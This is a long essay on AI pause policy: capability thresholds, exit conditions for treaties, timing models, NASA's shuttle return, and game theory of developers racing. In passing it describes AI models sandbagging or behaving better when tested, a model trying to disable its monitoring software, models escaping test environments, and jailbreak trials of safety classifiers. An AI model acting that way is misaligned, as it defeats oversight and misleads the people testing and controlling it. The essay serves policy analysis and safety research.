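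One proposed threshold was based on tests of whether a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. Development would stop when a model could do 80 percent of the necessary subtasks with 80 percent reliability, and would resume once the developer had shown that the associated risks wouldn't arise.

This threshold includes a buffer. Suppose a model must complete ten steps in a row, without retries, to copy itself. If it succeeds at each step 80 percent of the time, it would complete all ten about 11 percent of the time (0.8^10), and a model that only just met the threshold would also be unreliable at a fifth of the subtasks. But at 95 percent reliability per step, it would complete all ten about 60 percent of the time. If reliability rises quickly, a buffer that looks wide may last only a few months.

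Immediate pauses have advantages too, as some supporters of conditional pauses admitted. They are easier to explain, harder to game, and less likely to come too late.

### Would a pause in 2023 have helped?

With hindsight, some supporters of conditional policies think a global pause in 2023 would have been a mistake. The world would have lost a lot of useful alignment research and a chance to learn about AI, while hardly reducing the risk of catastrophe.

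One critic in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, who wanted faster action, agrees that a short pause in recent years would have achieved little on its own, but would have supported one because it would have made later pauses much more likely. The critic's ideal stopping point was roughly the level of capability they expected AI to reach in early 2027. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) warns that a premature pause could instead make later ones less likely, because people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Both views are guesses about politics, and there has been no general pause to test them on.

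PauseAI has a different argument for stopping early, taken from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. When a deadline is uncertain, people should act as if it were as near as it could be. This is good advice about preparing for a pause, since treaties take years to negotiate. It is less convincing as a reason to start one, because a pause that starts too early may end before the danger arrives. In an example from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), two rival countries can sustain a pause for only about 19 months, because growing stocks of chips make secret cheating faster.

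Countries can prepare for a pause long before it begins. In Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 but pause only in 2035, when AI matches top human experts. That gives them six years to set up inspections, but if AI reached that level in 2029, a pause in 2035 would come six years too late.

### Two models of when to pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper asks how long people alive today should want to wait before somebody launches superintelligence. Like Carlsmith, Bostrom weighs safety progress against the people who die of other causes in the meantime. In the simplest version of the model that includes safety progress, the best wait in years is

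t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here p₀ is the risk of catastrophe from launching now, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before a successful launch (2.5 percent) and m₁ after it (about 0.07 percent).

Suppose the initial risk is 50 percent. If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a wait of about nine years. If it removes 50 percent a year, the wait is about four years, and if it removes 90 percent, under two. But if it removes only 1 percent a year, it is best not to wait at all, because delay causes more deaths than it prevents.

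A more detailed version lets the rate of safety progress vary. Bostrom assumes that progress is moderate until developers have a system ready to become artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term the paper deliberately defines loosely. Researchers can then study that system itself, so progress is very fast for some weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, and then slower. On these assumptions, it is often best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely. If tests can reveal how risky the system is, launching sooner after good results and later after bad ones is better than launching on a fixed date.

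*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes the burst of safety progress, which is plausible. More worryingly, it simplifies by assuming that catastrophe can happen only at launch, so people can safely study an unreleased AGI in the laboratory. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in 2026, which is a reason to doubt this. The paper also counts only the interests of people who already exist. In a discussion of the paper, Bostrom said that this was not necessarily the right view all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

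In Gan's model of an 18-month period of rapid AI progress, pausing at the start is usually best. The period begins when AI can automate software engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts. The value of one more month of pause is mA − w, where m is the safety knowledge the month adds, A is the total danger still ahead, and w is the danger of spending another month with the current model. As development continues, A shrinks and w grows, so in Gan's scenario an extra month stops being worthwhile around month 16.

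A twelve-month pause at the start, with research compute moved to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. If stronger models eventually make safety research three times as productive, and half of what researchers learn early on becomes useless later, the best time to start the pause becomes about month nine. Waiting until then helps only slightly, leaving a 27 percent chance of catastrophe instead of the 30 percent from pausing at the start.

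These results conflict less than they seem to, because Gan's starting point is already far beyond the AI of 2023. Neither model supports a long pause years before AI can do much of the work of AI research. The models differ on whether to stop at that point or continue to AGI first. The answer depends largely on whether safety lessons from weaker AI systems still apply to stronger ones. If they do, a lower threshold is the better choice.

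### How triggers fail

Waiting for a warning sign works only if people still treat it as a warning when it comes. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay that suggests they probably won't, describes a hypothetical commitment from 2020 to pause if an AI seemed to deceive people, broke out of containment in a toy example, or showed some ability to act as an agent. Models have now done all of these things, or nearly. The essay therefore argues that developers should honour the commitment they would have made and pause until safety researchers agree on protections and those protections are in place.

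Nobody made that commitment, and warning signs are easy to pick in hindsight. A rule against "some degree of agentic capabilities" would have stopped a lot of harmless software. But the essay is right that a capability can seem alarming in advance and ordinary once it arrives. Developers can guard against this by publishing dated thresholds before they know which model will cross them. If they later change a threshold, they should have to disclose whether any current model would have crossed the old one.

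Anthropic changed its thresholds for AI research in February 2026. The next threshold had been a model that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company, at which point Anthropic would have had to explain in detail how it had made the risks acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) reports that the new policy kept only a higher threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause.

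One of Anthropic's reasons for changing the policy was that the old version gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because the consequences were so burdensome. That is a real problem, but raising the threshold is a convenient way to solve it. A critic in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that a promise to pause isn't a commitment if the company can rewrite it at any time. In Anthropic's defence, Williams and Freund point out that the change didn't weaken any protection already in place. Outsiders can spot this kind of failure by comparing the old and new policies, especially when a model is close to the old threshold and well short of the new one.

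Tests can also miss a capability. A model that fails with one set of instructions may succeed with better instructions, extra training or more tools. The mistake becomes visible when someone gets a much higher score from the same model, or when users discover the ability after release. Developers can reduce the risk by giving skilled testers enough time to get the model's best performance. They should also use outside testers, because a company may, intentionally or not, test its own model in a way that keeps it below the threshold. Tests can also overstate a capability if a model passes by repeating answers from its training data. In that case, its score should drop on new versions of the same tasks.

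A model that can tell it is being tested might do badly on purpose or behave better than it would elsewhere, so even a careful test could give the wrong result. If testers notice that the model's written reasoning mentions a test, or that it behaves differently when they make the test look more like ordinary use, a low score doesn't show that the model is below the threshold. An if-then commitment should therefore state what happens when the tests stop being informative. The cautious rule is to require the protections anyway, much as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it could no longer show that the risk was low.

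## Writing the conditions for resuming

A developer that stops after a failed test still has to decide what would count as passing. Governments that agree to limit AI have the same problem on a larger scale, and few people have worked on it. Finke points out that early proposals naturally concentrated on the limits, and some people see the lack of an agreed way to end them as an obstacle to any international deal. Finke's paper compares how such a deal might end.

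In Finke's scenario, the NATO countries and China agree to cap the compute that anyone may use to train a model. Once a stated condition holds, they raise the cap, and they can keep raising it in steps until it no longer restricts anyone. Some countries with weaker but not negligible AI industries stay outside the agreement. No member can remotely shut down another's chips, so members comply mainly to protect their reputations.

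Under a cap like this, developers can still make progress by improving their algorithms and training data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. If that continues, a cap left unchanged for five years will by the end allow models that would have needed 243 times as much compute at the start. Members could therefore far exceed the capabilities the cap was meant to allow before the condition for resuming is met.

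### How treaties end

Finke looked at treaties on arms and the environment, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change. None of them has criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Instead, they have end dates and rules for countries that want to leave. START, a 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their nuclear forces, was to last 15 years, with a possible five-year extension. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date, but either side could leave if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk, and the United States left in 2002.

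The naval treaty is a useful parallel because it set numerical limits, such as tonnage and gun size, on warships that nobody had built yet. Under Article XXIII, which the National Library of New Zealand has online, the treaty ran until 31 December 1936, and any member could end it on that date by giving two years' notice. The UK Parliament's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1922), an online record of the treaty, dates Japan's notice to 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. The treaty therefore ended on the first day it could, less than 15 years after its signature, and Finke is wrong to say that Japan gave notice at the end of a 24-year period.

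Finke cites the "relative success" of the naval treaty as a reason to leave out a withdrawal clause if no outside country could catch up. With the dates corrected, the treaty is a less encouraging precedent. It stayed in force for its fixed term and ended at the first opportunity, though Finke notes that several members broke it in spirit or outright. The notice period gave governments two years to consider what would come next, as a statement from the time reproduced by ibiblio pointed out, but nobody had to show that a naval arms race had become less dangerous before the treaty ended.

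The lack of precedent isn't a strong argument against writing exit criteria for AI. Countries that give up biological weapons have little reason to describe the conditions for making them again, because they don't expect to want them back, but most governments that limited AI would hope to resume development.

### Seven kinds of exit and one that nobody chose

Finke grades possible conditions by accuracy, verifiability, sovereignty and precedent. An accurate condition holds only when the risk has fallen, even though companies will try to satisfy it with as little effort as possible and opponents of AI may try to keep it from ever holding. A verifiable condition leaves no doubt about whether it holds. A condition preserves sovereignty if it leaves a country some way out when it changes its mind about the risks, and it has precedent if something similar has worked before.

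Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less frightened governments would give more weight to the other three.

The table shows Finke's grades for seven kinds of condition. The last row, which is not Finke's, applies the same criteria to how a funding slump ends.

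| What ends or loosens the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
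| Conditions to be written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |
| Investor confidence returns | Low | High | High | High |

Anyone can see when investor confidence has returned, because companies' spending plans and bond interest rates are public. This condition doesn't require any government to give up power, and investors came back after the AI sell-offs of early 2025 and June 2026. But we can learn almost nothing from their return about whether AI has become safer. They might even return at a bad time, since an impressive new model could both attract investors and be more dangerous than the last one. The row has more high grades than any of Finke's, but adding up grades would be a mistake, because an exit condition with low accuracy is not much use, however well it does on everything else.

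Some of Finke's grades look generous. Finke gives a medium for accuracy to a limit that ends when AI has caused no incidents for a while. But the models people use under a cap are weaker than the ones that would follow, and Finke concedes that their good record would be little evidence about their successors. Anyone who wants the limit to stay could also easily stage incidents. One tracker counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors.

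### Five years to write the conditions

Finke recommends putting off the hardest part, which is deciding the conditions for raising the cap. The agreement would last five years, and its members would set up an organisation to propose those conditions. They would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the members couldn't agree on conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it.

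The model for this is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which countries agreed to study the damage to the ozone layer. They agreed on binding limits two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. AI is advancing much faster than ozone depletion did, so Finke would impose the limits first and then work out how to lift them.

The four-month notice period comes from a worry about countries outside the agreement. If one of them obtained enough chips to match the leaders, it would still have to build a data centre, and the fastest so far took about four months. The members could use that time to stay ahead. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) requires twelve months' notice. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the other members may use those months to make sure that the departing country can't go on to build superintelligence. The choice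 between short and long notice depends on whether outsiders or a departing member are the greater threat, and therefore on how many outsiders are close to the frontier.

Finke's plan is weak if the members disagree. Since an extension needs their agreement, a government that wanted to resume could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the limits to expire. The plan would then amount to a fixed date, which Finke grades low for accuracy. Keeping the cap until the members accept a condition would be safer, and any country that can't tolerate this could use the withdrawal clause, but fewer countries might sign.

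### Conditions that others have proposed

The best-known exit condition is in the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would stay in place until a "broad scientific consensus" holds that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. In a poll the institute released at the same time, 64 percent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

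The wording leaves open who counts as a scientist, how many of them make a consensus, and how to measure public support. The ban is "not lifted before" both conditions hold, so governments could keep it even after that. This vagueness is normal for a statement of principle and probably made it easier for tens of thousands of people to sign, but a law would need much more detail.

PauseAI has described its condition for resuming development in at least two ways. On the same page, it calls for a broad consensus on safety and says development should resume when "provably safe AI becomes possible". The two conditions could be met decades apart, because most experts might come to trust a method that nobody can prove safe, as they trust aircraft. PauseAI (2024) also proposes an international agency that would approve large training runs one at a time. The group accepts that alignment may be unsolvable,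 in which case nobody should ever train such systems.

Scher and colleagues list several possible conditions, though they leave the details open:

- Alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous models.
- A single AI project, which the whole world can monitor, is proceeding with caution.

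They add that world leaders may also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power before lifting the limits. PauseAI opposes putting all development in one organisation, because that would create a single point of failure.

Each goal added to the conditions for resuming makes them harder to meet. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, warned in a debate with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute that political pressure would produce rules such as "the model cannot result in job loss". He argued that industries with something to lose would use these rules to block useful technology (transcript published by Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*). That is a good reason to tie a safety pause to the few dangers that justified it and to deal with unemployment through other laws.

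### Why alignment milestones are hard to write

Progress in preparedness is the only kind of condition that Finke grades highly for accuracy. Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with things like cyberattacks and economic upheaval. But nobody has written such a condition yet. Finke only sketches several versions and doesn't recommend any of them.

Conditions for resuming are hard to write partly because alignment has no agreed unit of measurement. Researchers can count how often a model misbehaves in a test, but they want to know how it would behave in situations they can't safely create, such as a real chance to escape human control.

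Developers will also work towards whatever the condition measures. If a pause is costing a company billions of dollars a month, its engineers will look for the quickest way to meet the condition. Suppose training may resume once a model stops lying to its testers. The engineers could train it on similar tests until it passes, but they might produce a model that is honest only when it recognises a test, or one that lies more skilfully.

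Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 percent or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Finke suspects that American and Chinese experts, if surveyed now, would give many contradictory answers about which risks matter and how to address them, but expects their views to converge as the risks become clearer. Until they do, the answer will depend largely on who selects the experts.

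### What each kind of evidence would miss

Governments could appoint an expert panel and ask it, for example, to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the limits. A panel can weigh many kinds of evidence, including evidence nobody expected when the pause began. But nobody can check such a forecast in time to correct a mistake, such as an estimate of 1 percent when the true figure is 10. Governments may also refuse to be bound by a panel that is more cautious or less cautious than they are.

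The panel could instead judge whether researchers have solved a list of specific problems, much as mathematicians judge solutions to the Millennium Prize Problems. The list would give researchers a clear target, but the panel wouldn't consider dangers that aren't on it.

Adversarial testing means paying skilled people to make a model misbehave. Finke describes a 2025 trial of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters against dangerous requests. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers to ten forbidden questions. Many got some of them answered, but nobody found a method that worked on all ten. In a challenge open to the public, several people beat all ten within five days.

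Even zero failures in 3,000 hours of testing would not prove much. If failures occur at random, that result is still compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with one failure every 1,000 hours. At that rate, attackers who spent 100,000 hours on the system could expect about 100 successes. This kind of test also deals mainly with misuse by people, and is less informative about a model with harmful aims of its own, which may cause harm only when nobody is testing it.

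Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. Some hope to list all the concepts, or "features", that a model uses and to explain its outputs in terms of them. An exit condition could require a complete explanation for a model above some level of capability. This might catch a model that behaves well for bad reasons, which ordinary testing would miss. But researchers have no agreed definition of a complete explanation, and the few percent of a model's behaviour that they can't explain might include the part that matters for safety. They would still have to decide which features are dangerous.

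The most demanding candidate is mathematical proof. Finke describes a plan by Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro to extract the algorithms from a neural network and prove that they meet written safety requirements. A correct proof covers every case, including those that no tester would think of, but only for the properties in the requirements. Engineers could plausibly specify "never sends data to an outside computer", but "never harms anyone" is much harder to specify. Many developers regard the whole approach as intractable.

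Finke doesn't think any of these would be enough alone. Together they would work better because they fail in different ways. A model that has learned to pass behavioural tests may still show internal signs of deception, and a panel could notice that both sets of tests miss a new danger.

### Improving a weak condition

The developer whose model tried to switch off its monitoring software might say in its first draft, "Training will resume when we are confident that the problem has been fixed." Real drafts can be almost as loose. An earlier treaty draft from MIRI, which appears in If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, would let an international agency pause worrying training runs "until they deem it safe" to proceed. That takes the decision away from the developer, but the agency could still accept any evidence it liked.

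The company could start by letting an outside laboratory decide whether the conditions for resuming are met, and by promising that its new monitoring system will catch at least 99 percent of attempts to disable it. That percentage means little unless the company also specifies the number of trials. If the laboratory makes 100 attempts and allows one miss, a system that misses one attempt in 50 on average would still pass about 40 percent of the time. With 500 attempts and one miss allowed, that system would almost never pass, and even a system that misses one in 100 would pass only about 4 percent of the time.

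The company also has to limit retries. If it could submit that last system ten times, it would have about a one in three chance of passing at least once by luck. A better condition might read:

> An outside laboratory will test our new monitoring system on 500 varied attempts to disable it, none of which we have seen. Half will come from the paused model and half from the laboratory's own specialists. The system passes if it misses no more than one. We may submit a system twice a year. The laboratory will publish its result within 60 days. If it needs longer, it will explain why, and the pause will continue. After a pass, we may train for 30 days with a tenth of the planned compute. We may move to full scale if the system passes again on the newly trained model. We will stop within a day if anyone discovers a real attempt that the system missed, or if the laboratory finds that the model behaves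 differently when it thinks it is being tested. We will change this condition only with the laboratory's consent, and we will publish the old and new versions together.

This condition is still far from a guarantee. It covers one kind of misbehaviour, and the laboratory's attempts may be less inventive than those of a stronger model. But an outsider could tell whether the company had met it, which nobody could do with the first draft. It also gives the company a reason to finish the work, because the company can see what would let it restart.

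### Lifting limits in stages

The small training run in this example matters even more when a whole industry has paused. PauseAI cites a warning from the researcher Nora Belrose about a long pause during which chips keep improving. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years, it would be 16 times as great after ten years and 256 times after twenty. If governments then lifted every limit at once, developers might catch up too fast for anyone to test the new models properly. PauseAI would therefore also pause the relevant hardware improvements.

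A treaty can relax its limits gradually. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of what GPT-4 used, and requires approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10^22. MIRI explains that a technical body could update these thresholds unless the United States or China vetoed the change, and could authorise specialised runs for purposes such as safety research. Inspectors could pause an approved run if it alarmed them. Member countries could begin with runs that help safety researchers, then permit slightly larger general models, and raise the cap again only after testing those models.

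Whoever sets the steps has to allow for better algorithms, which can make an increase in the compute cap much larger than it looks. If the cap triples and algorithms have become three times as efficient since the last increase, developers get the equivalent of nine times as much compute.

Some people would limit the pace from the beginning instead of halting first. Axios' *First look* (2026) covers a July 2026 essay that recommends a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries move towards superintelligence slowly and openly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke to Axios about the proposal, wants companies to share everything except their model weights so that outsiders can check their work. A slowdown avoids a single decision to restart, but it needs an exit condition for every step, and developers who are already moving may find it harder to stop at a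 step they fail.

### The Space Shuttle's return to flight

NASA once had to meet a published list of conditions while under pressure to resume shuttle flights. In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth because foam from its fuel tank had knocked a hole in its wing during launch. NASA stopped flying shuttles, and accident investigators made 29 recommendations, 15 of which they wanted NASA to carry out before the next flight. According to Spaceflight Now, the head of NASA promised to follow the recommendations exactly and set up an outside group to check that NASA did.

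In June 2005 the Return to Flight Task Group reported that NASA had met 12 of the 15 conditions. But the group's *Executive Summary* (2005) shows that the three failures were closely related to the accident. The fuel tank still shed debris that could cripple a shuttle, NASA had not made the shuttle tough enough to withstand it, and astronauts had no dependable way to repair the damage in orbit. The successes included a new definition of "foreign object debris" and better storage of photographs. The group warned readers not to treat its count as a measure of safety, and left the decision to fly to NASA.

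The shuttle Discovery took off on 26 July. Cameras showed a large piece of foam falling off the tank and barely missing the shuttle (PBS, 2005). NASA grounded the fleet again while Discovery was still in orbit. "Until we've fixed this, we're not ready to fly," the shuttle programme's manager said, as quoted in *Multiple Pieces of Foam Fly in Shuttle Launch, Forcing Fleet Grounding*.

Seven members of the review group had written down their concerns before the launch. *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005) describes how NASA kept working towards a launch date that seemed close, so its engineers passed over better solutions that would have taken longer. The pause lasted more than two years anyway. Engineers often built equipment before anyone had written down what it had to do. The fuel tank team worked hard to meet its limits on debris, but NASA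 then found that the limits didn't match what the shuttle could survive. When it became clear that a repair method wouldn't be ready, managers decided that it was no longer mandatory. The seven members wrote that changing requirements in this way "sends a strong message to everyone that nothing is mandatory".

In NASA's defence, the investigators had asked for a programme to eliminate all debris from the tank, which proved impossible. If NASA had treated this as an absolute condition, the shuttle would never have flown again. The outside group also published the three conditions NASA had failed to meet before the launch, and when foam came off, NASA suspended flights again within days. A frontier AI developer could copy both practices. It should also decide in advance which conditions are essential, so that passing several easy ones can't make up for failing the most important one.

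### When a pause has no reachable exit

Critics of conditional pauses say that a pause becomes a ban if nobody can meet the condition for ending it. One reader of thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever had both a scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. PauseAI mentions Bostrom's related worry that fear of AI might grow until all AI development became taboo. Its answer is to state clearly when development should resume. That helps only if the condition is achievable, and a condition like "provably safe" may not be achievable.

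Ball makes a stronger version of this objection. He argues that to find out whether superintelligence is safe, researchers have to build at least large parts of it and study them in a restricted setting. If they must prove it safe before building it, they can never collect the evidence. Exempting approved researchers would give a small group a monopoly, which Ball also considers dangerous. He said that a statement against ever building superintelligence would have bothered him less than one against building it "until proven safe". Kokotajlo, who had signed the statement, thought that phrase was probably a concession to people like Ball.

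Conditions that apply to one step at a time avoid much of this problem. Before training a slightly larger model, a developer has to show that it can control the models it has and that the next one is unlikely to be much more dangerous. It doesn't have to prove that superintelligence is safe. The evidence grows as development continues. This works less well near the end because, as Scher and colleagues argue, the hardest alignment problems may appear only in systems so capable that humans couldn't recover from a failure. At that point, somebody has to either accept a risk that no earlier test has measured directly or decide not to continue.

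The standard for resuming can fall short of certainty. In his debate with Tegmark, Ball pointed out that regulators check that parts, such as a jet engine's turbine blades, meet detailed standards, and don't usually ask companies to prove a negative, such as that a plane will never crash. Tegmark later gave the example of nuclear power, where a company must show by calculation that the risk of a meltdown is below a set limit before it starts building a reactor. Ball replied that the practice is much more complicated, because informal guidelines also push companies towards some technologies and away from others. Frontier AI has few detailed standards or agreed risk limits so far, and writing them would be a good use of a pause.

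No legal wording can make a pause permanent if everyone wants to end it, because international treaty law lets all the parties to an agreement end it together at any time, as Finke points out. The more realistic danger is that one powerful member refuses to end it, or that an agency keeps the limits because nobody ever gets blamed for being too careful. A regular review, like the one every three years in the MIRI draft, reduces this danger. The reviewers could be required to raise the cap, keep it, or rewrite a condition that has proved to be a bad test.

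The reviewers would need to find out why nobody had met the condition. If even a safe model couldn't pass the test, they should replace it. But if developers keep failing a fair test because they can't control their models, the condition is meant to cause a long halt, even if critics call it a ban. They should still weigh the harms and risks of waiting, including the deaths that Carlsmith counts and the growing chance that somebody builds superintelligence in secret. If they decide to resume for those reasons, they should say so openly and not pretend the developers have passed.

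## Making developers and governments keep to a pause

A developer can write a clear exit condition and still abandon its pause within weeks because a rival has announced a better model. Whoever slows down is at a disadvantage immediately, while much of the benefit depends on what everyone else does. A pause therefore needs a way to hold each party to it when that party would gain by breaking it.

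### Why two developers race when both would rather not

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose between slowing down and racing. The table shows how good each outcome is for them, with A's score first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B would both rather slow down together, for 3 each, than race together, for 1 each. But if B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing, and if B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so they both race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios applied the term to the AI companies in July 2026.

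Now suppose that A and B have agreed to slow down, and that either one gets 0 if caught cheating, perhaps because a government shuts its data centres. If the chance of being caught is p, cheating is worth 4 × (1 − p) on average, and keeping the agreement is worth 3. Keeping the agreement is therefore at least as good as cheating once p reaches 25 percent. This is encouraging, because inspectors could miss almost three cheats out of four and cheating would still be the worse choice.

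That figure depends on a severe penalty. If a caught cheat keeps some of its gains and gets 2 instead of 0, inspectors have to catch half of all cheats. If it gets 3 or more, catching every cheat isn't enough.

It also assumes that A trusts B completely. If A thinks B will keep the agreement only with probability q, A also has to consider what happens if B races. In that case A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing too, assuming that nobody enforces an agreement both sides have broken. Slowing is then better for A only if q is at least 1/(4p). When inspectors catch half of all cheats, A has to think B is at least 50 percent likely to comply. When they catch only a quarter, A has to be certain. A 25 percent detection rate is therefore too low to start a pause between parties that doubt each other, though it can sustain one between parties that comply and trust each other completely.

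Real pauses also involve more developers than the two in the table. If five rivals each have an independent 90 percent chance of complying, the chance that all five comply is only 59 percent. The table gives A and B equal scores, whereas a developer in second place may object to an agreement that keeps it there. It also leaves out the timing of penalties, which only work if they arrive before the cheating developer has won. If inspectors discover a secret training run a year after it produced a decisive advantage, there may be nobody left who can impose the penalty.

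Repetition makes cooperation easier. If A and B face the same choice repeatedly, and cheating once makes the other developer race in every later round, then slowing is in each developer's interest even without an outside penalty, as long as there is at least a one in three chance of another round. Ordinary businesses keep many agreements for this reason. It stops working if developers believe the next model could decide the contest permanently, and some people in AI believe superintelligence could do that.

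The score of 4 for racing alone may also be wrong. Suppose that racing alone ends in catastrophe with probability r, and that a catastrophe scores 0. If r is above 25 percent, racing alone is worth less than the 3 for slowing together, and neither developer wants to cheat even without inspectors. If r is 10 percent, inspectors need to catch only about 17 percent of cheats. This calculation favors racing by counting human extinction as no worse than a fine, but it also assumes that slowing together is perfectly safe. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is may therefore also disagree about whether there is any dilemma. Convincing developers that they would lose control of what they built can reduce the need for inspections.

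### A funding slump needs nobody's agreement

When lenders stop lending, a developer that needs their money has to slow down, even if it hasn't signed an agreement and doesn't trust its rivals. It also can't cheat by training in secret, because it can't afford to. If A and B both depend on outside capital, a slump can put them in the top left corner of the table even if they never communicate.

But a funding slump affects developers unequally. If developer A relies on investors and developer B has a large cash reserve or a government behind it, A slows while B races ahead. That is the worst outcome for A, and it may also be the worst for safety if A was the more careful of the two. When funding returns, nothing restrains either of them.

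A slump can still be a good time to sign an agreement, because there is less to gain from racing when money is scarce. Suppose a slump lowers the score for racing alone from 4 to 3.2. Inspectors then need to catch only about 6 percent of cheats to make slowing worthwhile, but they need to catch 25 percent again once funding recovers. Governments that reach a deal during a slump should therefore design the inspections and penalties for a boom. Otherwise the deal will fail when funding recovers, which is when it starts to matter.

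### Promises that a company can rewrite

A company policy is the weakest way to commit to a pause, because the company it binds can change it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put the required protections in place, until version 3 dropped that promise in February 2026.

Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful developer stops while its rivals carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its chance to study the most capable models. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

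Critics object that a promise the company can rewrite isn't a commitment. That is hard to dismiss here, because the company abandoned the promise under strong competition, which was the obvious test of it.

 

If Anthropic had paused alone in early 2026, it would probably have delayed frontier AI very little. But other developers and governments now have less reason to believe the next promise, from Anthropic or anyone else. A promise to pause if certain named rivals also paused would have been safer to make and easier to keep, because it would never have required the company to stop while every other developer continued.

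Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own if-then policy, has allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Setting out these conditions in advance is more honest than quietly dropping a safeguard, but if every developer had such a clause, one careless release could lead all of them to relax their rules.

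A company that voluntarily promises to pause usually also decides when the promise applies. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Nolan reported that several outside experts thought the incident might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's policy. OpenAI had promised to pause development at that level until it had better controls. The company paused some training but had not confirmed whether the incident met the threshold.

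### Joint pledges and employees

A joint pledge improves on a company policy because each signatory gets the others' restraint in return for its own. Breaking it also embarrasses a company in front of its peers. But embarrassment matters little compared with leading in AI, and competition law may prevent companies from making such a pledge.

Employees can put more immediate pressure on their employer by resigning, refusing certain work, or telling outsiders what it is doing. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*.

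Recruitment can also help. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new recruits who were attracted by one of the company's safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He is describing his own company's good influence, but the mechanism is believable because skilled researchers are scarce.

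Researchers may not stay scarce. By June 2026, Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's code. The more of the work AI does, the less it harms a company when a worried researcher leaves, so employees who want to use this kind of pressure have a reason to do it soon.

### Laws and treaties

A law can bind developers that would never sign a pledge, and a company can't repeal it. So far, American laws on frontier AI mostly require transparency. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes Anthropic's support for laws in California, New York and Illinois, and for the principle behind them that developers should disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. These requirements let outsiders see more of what a developer is doing, but they don't stop it from training the next model, even when the disclosures reveal a danger.

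The legislators who sponsored such laws thought the summer's incidents made the matter more urgent. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 3 September 2026), they called the behaviour of recent AI agents alarming and a "warning shot".

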